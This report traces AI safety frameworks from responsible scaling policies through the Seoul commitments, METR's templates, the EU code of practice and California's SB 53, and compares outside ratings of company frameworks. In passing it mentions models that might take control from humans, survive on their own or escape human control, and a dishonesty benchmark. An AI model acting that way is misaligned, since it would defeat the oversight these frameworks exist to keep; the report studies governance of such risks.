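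Google DeepMind was the least definite of the three. Its framework described several levels of security and of limits on use, but did not yet assign a required level to each dangerous capability. When a model triggered an early warning, the company would make a plan, weighing benefits and risks. It described the framework as exploratory and hoped to have it fully working by early 2025. Testing at sixfold intervals requires a margin of at least sixfold. Google DeepMind set no figure for the margin, but said its early warnings should trigger before a model could reach a critical level between tests.

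ARC Evals' influence is clearest at Anthropic, which thanked the organisation for advice and used tests developed with its help. OpenAI recognised others for publishing responsible scaling policies, with a link to ARC Evals' proposal, but did not say that ARC Evals had helped write its framework. Google DeepMind said that a wider conversation about "responsible capability scaling", the British government's term, had informed its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published theirs by then, so it is hard to tell how much Google DeepMind took from ARC Evals and how much from its competitors.

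### Was it a pause?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. When responsible scaling policies appeared that autumn, people worried about AI risk had to decide whether they were a more practical kind of pause or a way to avoid one.

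Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who was involved in drafting its policy, thought responsible scaling policies were better than the letter. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably knows what would justify ending it, and should ask companies to adopt that condition. He also argued that companies and governments would find it easier to give up possible future profits than present ones, and that once several companies had made such commitments, governments could impose them on the rest by law.

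Hubinger's case depended on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. Hubinger thought researchers could already do this reliably, given careful engineering and the ability to fine-tune the model. A safety evaluation measures whether a model would try, and he accepted that nobody knew how to do that for a model capable of taking control from humans. He wanted policies to explicitly leave the safety evaluation for such models unspecified. Companies would have to fill that gap by learning to understand the inner workings of their models, or stop scaling.

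Anthropic's first policy supports part of this. It contained real conditions for a pause, some of them expensive to meet. But at ASL-3 the conditions for continuing to train were mainly security measures that engineers broadly knew how to build, so a pause would last about as long as it took to build them. Anthropic had not yet written the conditions for ASL-4, where a long pause was much more likely, but had promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model. The policy therefore had the gap Hubinger described, but the company subject to the pause would fill it.

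A defender of the letter made the related point, in reply to Hubinger, that a company pausing until it believes its model is safe still faces the competition that drove it to build the model, and so has every reason to resume quickly. The defender wanted developers to prove to an outside body that continuing was safe, with no presumption that they would succeed. A voluntary policy alone does not meet this objection, but Hubinger also wanted governments to make the policies mandatory, which would meet much of it.

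*Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice* pointed out another limitation, that the commitments depended only on the risks a developer noticed. On this view, an evaluation can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. ARC Evals' early work supports the warning. Its team did not believe that its agents had revealed GPT-4's full abilities, and it had not been able to fine-tune the model before release, although Hubinger's confidence in capability tests rested on fine-tuning.

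### Was it risk management?

Simeon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, had spent several months studying safety standards in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. He argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) that the new policies left out the step those industries start with. A risk manager first decides what likelihood and severity of harm are acceptable, then identifies what could go wrong, estimates the risk, and reduces it to within that limit. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to keep the theoretical chance of core damage to one in 10,000 years.

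ARC Evals and Anthropic had set limits on capabilities without saying what probability of disaster those limits corresponded to. Campos asked why the sample threshold for biological weapons referred to most people with a life sciences degree, and whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could make a weapon. He also objected to Anthropic's claim that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, because "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

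One reply is that nobody could have supplied good numbers. Engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, but the chance that someone will misuse a model depends on human intentions and on abilities the model may not have yet. Campos answered that nuclear engineers had also lacked data in the 1970s and learned to estimate risks by doing it repeatedly. His own figures show the difficulty. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers around him for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported several answers above 1%, up to 5%. He did not say how many people he asked, and people in his circle were probably more worried than most.

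Even a poor estimate would have been useful, though, because it would have given the public something to dispute. If a company writes that it accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe, people can object that 1% is far too high, which is much harder to do with a threshold when nobody has said how much risk remains below it. Campos proposed that an independent panel estimate the yearly chance that each of several states would steal an ASL-3 model, along with the likely consequences, and publish its methods.

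Another practical worry was that a full risk assessment would delay every model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) showed how a developer could do most of the work before the final training run by setting its risk tolerance, modelling the possible harms and choosing its thresholds. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for new dangers would remain. This makes the procedure feasible, but the probabilities would still come largely from expert judgement.

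Campos complained that the policies did not look for risks systematically. This was a fair criticism of Anthropic's first version, which covered two sources of catastrophe. Anthropic also acknowledged that its evaluations were not comprehensive. The criticism applies less well to the framework OpenAI published two months later. Campos's preferred alternative, building on the general risk standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), was not obviously adequate either, since he conceded that experts from the medical device industry considered those standards extremely weak.

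Campos was most scathing about what he called the white knight clause. METR had suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if it believed competitors posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the state that its work was no longer safe. Campos thought this "kills commitments", because every AI company believes it is more responsible than its rivals.

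METR had a serious reason for the clause, since a policy that stops only careful companies could leave the most dangerous work to careless ones. Companies might also be reluctant to use the clause, because it required them to announce that their product could cause a catastrophe. But each company would decide for itself whether its rivals were dangerous enough to justify using it and whether it had run out of alternatives. Anthropic adopted a narrower version for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. It would consult governments before loosening its restrictions and make its case publicly as far as possible. Campos preferred this version but still did not think a company should decide whether to increase the risk to everyone else.

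### Would it displace regulation?

Both sides said voluntary policies were not enough, but they disagreed about how the policies would affect the chances of a law. Campos expected companies to promote a weak version as proof that they had the risks under control, and legislators to accept it because they couldn't tell it from a strong one. A reply to Christiano's essay on the subject went further, calling the policies a means of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants.

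ARC Evals revised *Responsible scaling practices* during this argument. The original version called the policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes and spoke of helping companies adopt versions that weren't "unduly burdensome". On 26 October 2023, a month after publication, ARC Evals changed the introduction to say that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It explained in a footnote that readers had worried about the text giving the opposite impression. The change gave critics a clear disclaimer, but it didn't bind the companies that were using the idea.

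In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano argued that the policies would make good laws more likely because they would give legislators tested procedures to copy and help establish that serious precautions can be necessary. He thought that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk by a factor of ten, though he gave no calculation for this figure. He added that people could still reasonably object to calling a remaining 1% chance of extinction "responsible". He acknowledged that he was not an expert on regulation and said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

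Hubinger agreed with Campos that the existing policies were insufficient but said this was beside the point. He cared more about whether an early, imperfect law would make a better one easier to pass, and he expected AI's growing economic importance to give legislators many more opportunities to act. Campos thought dangerous systems might arrive before anyone had time to revise a weak first law.

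Later events have partly supported Hubinger's view. The voluntary policies did not entirely prevent legislation, since California enacted Senate Bill 53. But the law lets companies choose their own thresholds and does not set the limit on acceptable risk that Campos had asked for.

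## 2024 and 2025: the proposal becomes a shared template and enters law

In May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third company to publish a safety framework. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, the European Union had a code of practice with the same basic parts, and a California law required the largest developers to write a framework and follow it. METR compared the companies' frameworks and drafted examples for others to adapt, while governments set the deadlines.

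### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a framework would explain how the company measured risks, the threshold at which it would consider a severe risk "intolerable", and how it would keep risks below that threshold. If no safeguard could do so, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

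The commitments follow the outline of METR's 2023 proposal but leave most of the content to the companies. METR had wanted thresholds based on what a model can do, but under the Seoul text companies could also base them on estimates of risk, existing safeguards or how they planned to release the model. Companies would take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their own governments "as appropriate". They also had to explain how outsiders such as academics and civil society groups took part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

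The commitments referred to "severe risks" without listing them, so people concerned about different dangers could support them. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, welcomed the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias. Beth Barnes of METR, also quoted in the British announcement, wanted international agreement on "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without safeguards.

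Four more companies signed later. The table shows what each of the twenty had published by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Published by December 2025 | First sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
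| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework about ten months after the deadline. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document covered on-device AI. Mistral had published nothing that METR counted, although it has signed the EU code. The code commits developers of the most advanced models to adopt a framework and notify the European AI Office of it.

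### METR's comparisons and drafts

METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, when it had only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare. That edition explained the purpose of each shared component and quoted the companies' texts. METR (2025) updated the comparison in March. The edition of 9 December 2025 covered twelve companies and also quoted the matching passages of the EU code and the California law.

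Anyone who has to write a framework in a few months can pick elements from the comparison. The danger is that common practices start to look sufficient. The first three companies chose their own thresholds and exceptions, and a newcomer that copies those choices will look normal whether or not they were good. METR says that listing a company's framework does not mean endorsing it, and that it hopes to encourage critique.

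METR also wrote drafts that a company could fill in. One of them, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. Full tests of dangerous abilities would cost such a company a lot and probably find little, so the company starts with inexpensive benchmarks. It can keep to light measures as long as its models score below a chosen level on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, score below another on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and have not been specially trained on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, stricter measures take effect immediately.

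METR left the levels blank and listed other scores beside them for reference. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its GPT-4o 57.4%. A company that wrote in 50% would have to start the stricter measures before its model matched GPT-4o, while one that wrote in 70% could wait until its model scored well above GPT-4o. The accompanying text, which companies can also edit, puts the levels "significantly below" both the experts and the reference models, which fits 50% better than 70%.

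Under the stricter measures, a company cannot scale up its leading model until an outside organisation has reviewed and approved its safety case, a structured argument that the next round of training will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. The company must also halt frontier development if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting its tests, that its security matches the model's abilities. An outside auditor checks its compliance every year. METR warned that even these measures might not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

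By 2025 METR was drafting with regulators in mind. It based an early version of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) on the third draft of the EU code, and the August version on the final code. In November METR added material from California's law and marked the text by legal source. The markings show whether a passage comes from the EU code's list of what a framework must contain, its call for a general description of the company's measures, the California law, or none of these. A company can use them to find what it has to keep and what it can delete.

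The EU code does not prescribe some parts of the template, including the sample risk tiers. In the August version, a model reaches the tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. METR took this security level from a report by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Before release, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

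For chemical and biological weapons, METR relied on decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had each taken precautions because one of their models might have crossed a similar threshold. METR would presume that any model with similar results on biological risk benchmarks had reached the tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, showed otherwise. A new developer can therefore apply the threshold without running its own laboratory trial, but any error in the three companies' judgement carries over to everyone who uses the draft.

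### Whether a template can avoid recommending

METR says its example drafts are "illustrative only and do not represent recommendations", and kept that statement in a later version of its index. Its disclaimer for the November 2025 example is stronger, saying that METR does not believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Signatories of the EU code commit to adopting a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that copied the example word for word would have a framework that, in METR's opinion, did not meet that standard.

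The disclaimer presumably makes it harder for a company to present a weak framework as METR-approved. But METR released the example into the public domain as both a Word file and a PDF, and offers to help companies that are considering a framework. A small team with a deadline will probably keep most of the headings, and anyone who wants to delete a clause will have to give a reason.

METR comes closest to avoiding a recommendation where it leaves a blank for the company to fill in with a number. The eight-hour figure for hacking is a suggestion, even though METR says developers should feel free to adopt something else. The inclusion of a third party that approves safety cases is also a suggestion, and METR does similar work itself. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but a framework that requires outside approval would give evaluators like METR more access and more influence over decisions.

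### The Frontier Model Forum and a Chinese framework

The leading companies also worked on the subject through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined the day before the Seoul announcement. The Forum followed its short briefs on components and thresholds with a series of technical reports in 2025, covering capability assessments in April, risk taxonomy and thresholds in June, mitigations later that month, and third-party assessments in August. Member firms run the Forum, so they oversee its advice on what should go into the frameworks they have to follow.

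METR lists the Forum's brief on components among its resources and describes it as a list of what frameworks contain. The Forum has not published a complete draft framework for a company to fill in. The brief is therefore less demanding for a company than METR's draft for smaller developers, with its four-week limit and outside approval.

The Forum has gone further into some specialised subjects, publishing work on nuclear security, tests in several languages, and managing advanced cyber risks within a framework. By contrast, METR's sample tier for weapons leaves out nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to obtain, and radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people.

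In China, a non-commercial laboratory drafted rules before the companies on METR's list had published any. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, released a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sets "yellow lines" for early warning signs and "red lines" for intolerable risks. A model that crosses only a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

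Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, had endorsed the Seoul commitments and said he looked forward to working with developers and evaluators on them. In December 2025, METR still listed three Chinese companies that had signed the commitments, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax, as having no framework. The laboratory could apply its framework to its own models but could not make those companies adopt it.

### The condition for stopping

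The halting condition changed as the idea spread. METR's 2023 proposal tied each kind of halt to a particular missing protection, so it was clear what would end the halt.

The Seoul version is broader and less specific. The sixteen companies agreed to set out processes for continuing "only if" they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme case, they agreed not to develop or deploy the model at all. Unlike METR's proposal, the Seoul text has no exception for a company that believes its competitors are more dangerous. But a company can set its threshold without anyone's approval, and if it sets a very high one, it may never have to stop.

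The companies then wrote their own conditions for halting development, which the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. A model that only did what other available tools could already do would not meet that condition. NVIDIA mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", but the passage does not define when a pause is necessary.

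Google DeepMind says it might consider a risk acceptable if, for example, a model's security matched that of other models with similar capabilities. Weak security could then be judged adequate if it were common across the industry. Anthropic's first policy had ruled out using other companies' models as the baseline for misuse because of a similar worry.

xAI uses numbers. It would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Both limits are easy to check, but a model could be dishonest 49% of the time and still pass the second.

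### The EU code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Seven of the twelve companies with frameworks have signed the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, whose framework has one of the more explicit halting conditions, has not signed.

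The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets a condition similar to the "only if" in the Seoul commitments. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). At Seoul the companies had promised to describe a process for such decisions, whereas the code applies the condition to the decision itself. It also explicitly covers a company's own use of a model it never sells.

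Several additions make the condition harder to avoid. A signatory must act when it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. It must not release an unacceptably risky model without restrictions, and if necessary it must withdraw or recall one already on the market. It must then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

A signatory must also leave a safety margin that accounts for the chance that the model will improve after the test, that testers failed to bring out its full ability, and that someone will get around the safeguards. Anthropic's first policy specified a numerical margin, whereas the code requires only an "appropriate" one.

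The company still decides what counts as acceptable, but it must justify that decision to a regulator. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a report with a detailed justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how it decided to go ahead. The report also includes test results and random samples of the model's answers. The code does not require the company to wait for the AI Office to approve the report, so the office may have to challenge a decision the company has already carried out.

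That depends on the AI Office having enough staff. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting called for its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold so that a small office would not have to examine many models far from the frontier.

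### California's retreat from a prohibition

California nearly enacted a stronger rule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that safety protocols were necessary but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to put their recommendations into law.

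SB 53 contains no such prohibition. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten subjects. One is how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer could meet this requirement by describing a process that never leads to a halt.

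The law does, however, require developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as requiring developers to write, implement and publish a safety protocol. By September, the committee described it as also explicitly requiring them to comply with that protocol. The same round of amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030 and given the state a way to check compliance, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

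If a company's framework includes a promise to stop, SB 53 makes breaking it a violation of state law. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Legal enforcement may give a developer a reason to be vague about when it would stop, because a precise promise is easier to break.

| Text | Condition for stopping | Who judges | Consequence of ignoring it |
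|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Stop development or deployment when the matching protection is missing | The company, with ways for outsiders to check | Public criticism |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "not develop or deploy" if risk stays above the threshold | The company, by its own threshold | Public and government criticism |
| EU code, July 2025 | "only proceed" if risks are acceptable | The company, with a justification for the AI Office | Loss of a simple way to show compliance with the AI Act |
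| SB 53, September 2025 | None, but the company must "comply with" its own framework | The company sets the rule | Civil penalty of up to $1 million |

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help novices make a biological weapon, and that its security is inadequate. Under METR's proposal, it would have to stop developing such models until it had improved its security. Under the EU code, it would have to stop if the risk was unacceptable under its own criteria, which it would have to justify. In California, whether it had to stop would depend on what it had already written in its framework.

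### How much influence the institutes had

METR has a strong claim to the original idea, which Anthropic credited to it in 2023. Its influence on the later texts is harder to establish.

The best evidence of borrowed wording comes from Microsoft's framework. METR's draft for smaller developers describes how to bring out a model's full ability. Testers fine-tune the model, make sure it is well "prompted and scaffolded", perhaps in a "multi-agent setup", and connect it to "whatever tools and plugins will maximize its odds of success". Microsoft's framework lists these steps in the same order and ends with "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But METR's draft is undated, so the match does not show who borrowed from whom, and both may have used an earlier text.

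By 2025, METR was also often passing on rules that companies and regulators had written. Its draft for smaller developers calls for full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses the same two triggers. METR's later example follows the EU code, and METR also gives technical assistance to the AI Office.

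Some other organisations received explicit credit. xAI's framework names SecureBio as a partner in building its test of biology and chemistry questions. The EU code names RAND's report on protecting model weights as an example of guidance that developers can measure their security against. California's legislators credited the companies in SB 53, whose findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The findings do not mention METR. Non-profits helped to get the law passed by campaigning for it. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it.

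The timing suggests that governments did more than METR to spread the practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found in November 2025 that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled since early that year, when the Seoul deadline fell. All twelve companies with frameworks had signed the Seoul commitments. According to the UK government, 27 countries also agreed at the Seoul summit to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, which may have encouraged companies to propose their own first. However, companies already willing to write a framework would have been more willing to sign, so the pledge may not have caused all the growth. Eight signatories had not published a full framework, so the pledge was not enough for every company. The most likely explanation is that METR provided a format and the summit gave most of the later companies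 a reason to use it.

A small group of people also worked on several of these texts. Yoshua Bengio endorsed the Seoul commitments, chaired the International AI Safety Report and was one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs for the EU safety chapter. Two of the other chairs and vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera and Marietje Schaake, contributed to the report's November 2025 update, as did Malcolm Murray of SaferAI. People who work together this closely can arrive at similar wording without a template, so it is difficult to attribute a clause to one institute.

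Some similarities may have arisen without borrowing. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already matched their protections to the hazard, and Access Now was asking for red lines on other uses of AI in 2020. The EU code requires developers to identify a risk, analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it is not. That sequence is closer to the industrial risk management that Simeon Campos defended in 2023 than to METR's proposal. But the code's risk tiers, which developers must define by what a model can do, are closer to METR's.

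METR's drafts included approval by an outside organisation before a company scales up a model, but none of the Seoul commitments, the EU code's condition for proceeding or SB 53 requires this. Evaluators gained more from the EU code's rules on access. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories generally cannot hold back an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure. SecureBio and similar groups had previously depended on each company's willingness to offer such terms.

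## 2024 to 2026: outside groups grade the frameworks and test whether pledges are kept

By 2025, AI companies had made enough public promises for outsiders to compare them. A group of academics checked whether companies had done what they promised the White House in 2023. SaferAI scored the text of the safety frameworks, and a campaigning non-profit graded companies on both text and conduct. Anthropic came first or second in all three assessments. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally.

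### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect model weights, reward people who reported flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these commitments.

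In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

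The average company satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. But those six were also among the first seven companies to sign, so membership may not explain their higher scores.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results table. The figures differ because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the table. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every danger the commitments named, and no company met the criterion on helping citizens understand AI.

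The best result, 92% for marking audio and images, is partly due to the scoring method, which gave the points to companies whose models produced neither. Without those four questions, the overall average would be 47%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, which does not show that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its weights. But at least one company satisfied each of the three questions on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

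The commitments are also too vague to show how much a company must do to count as "protecting children". Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI published its first company ratings in October 2024, based on everything the companies had made public. For SaferAI's next study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues looked only at the frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once.

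All six authors worked at SaferAI. They took their 65 criteria from the risk management method that Simeon Campos and others set out earlier in 2025. They grouped the criteria into four dimensions worth 25% each: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the results, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

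Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The weakest dimension was analysing and evaluating risk, where even that imaginary company would have reached only 39%. No company said what probability of a disaster it would accept. Nine of the twelve scored zero on searching for dangers that nobody had yet listed. The median score on measures against a model escaping human control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

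Campos had complained in 2023 that responsible scaling policies set no acceptable level of risk and included no systematic search for new dangers. He also co-wrote the study, so the low scores in these areas partly reflect his choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that nobody may yet know how to meet some of its criteria. That is a weaker excuse for low governance scores, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

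### A worked example: Anthropic's score

SaferAI built its ratings from scores for individual criteria. Anthropic got 25% for internal audit because it mentioned internal reviews but no audit department. It got 75% for external audit because it promised a review by outsiders about once a year, though only of whether it had followed its own procedures. The two criteria count equally, so Anthropic got 50% for audit. SaferAI then combined this score with those for the other parts of governance.

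| Part of governance | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 11.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% | 7.8 |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 48.7 |

Anthropic therefore scores 49% for governance. It scores 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them and 41% for treating them, which brings its average across the four dimensions to 34.25%. OpenAI scores 35%, 32%, 28% and 38% on the same dimensions, in the same order, for an average of 33.25%.

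Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on how much weight governance gets. If governance has weight *w* and the other three dimensions share the remainder equally, Anthropic scores 29.3 × (1 − *w*) + 49 × *w* and OpenAI scores 32.7 × (1 − *w*) + 35 × *w*. The scores are equal when *w* is about 0.19, so OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% instead of 25%. The table shows the result if SaferAI had left governance out.

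| Company | Published score | Score without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

G42 would drop from third to fifth. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote, so readers have reason to look closely at that result. SaferAI set the weights by its own judgement of what matters, and another expert could reasonably choose differently. But no company scored above 49% in any of the four dimensions, so no choice of weights would raise a company's overall score above that.

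### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect public evidence and send the companies a survey. Outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

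For the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using evidence up to 8 November 2025. For the summer edition (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The two new indicators cover military use and how companies respond to serious incidents.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Framework, Winter 2025 | Framework, Summer 2026 |
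|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

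Some of these changes are very small. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but that put it below 2.3, the minimum for a C+. Other changes are too large to dismiss. xAI's score fell by about half a point, mostly because of lower grades for governance and information sharing, and for the first time it did not answer the survey.

Two reviewers also left and one joined between editions. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much of a small change in a company's grade comes from the company and how much from the change of reviewers.

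The index and SaferAI's study are also only partly independent, because the Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied its underlying evidence for the summer edition. They still disagree about some companies. SaferAI put Meta's framework slightly ahead of Google DeepMind's, while the institute's panel put Google DeepMind well ahead in Winter 2025. In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues say that they gave credit only for explicit commitments in the framework, and that Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to the company's discretion.

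### Written promises and actual practice

SaferAI will give a company with a short, vague framework a low score even if its staff are careful. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. This is reasonable, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise it never made. The Future of Life Institute's survey provides some of the missing information, though the companies write the answers themselves.

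A company that does less than its framework promises is more worrying. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a company normally reports them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

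SaferAI also checks whether a company has written a threshold, not whether it is a good one. A company could score highly for a threshold that no model is likely to reach. Companies well behind the leaders may also find it easier to make promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the leading five. Cohere, for instance, came last overall but scored 75% for explaining how it would prioritize the most severe and likely risks, while OpenAI scored 10%.

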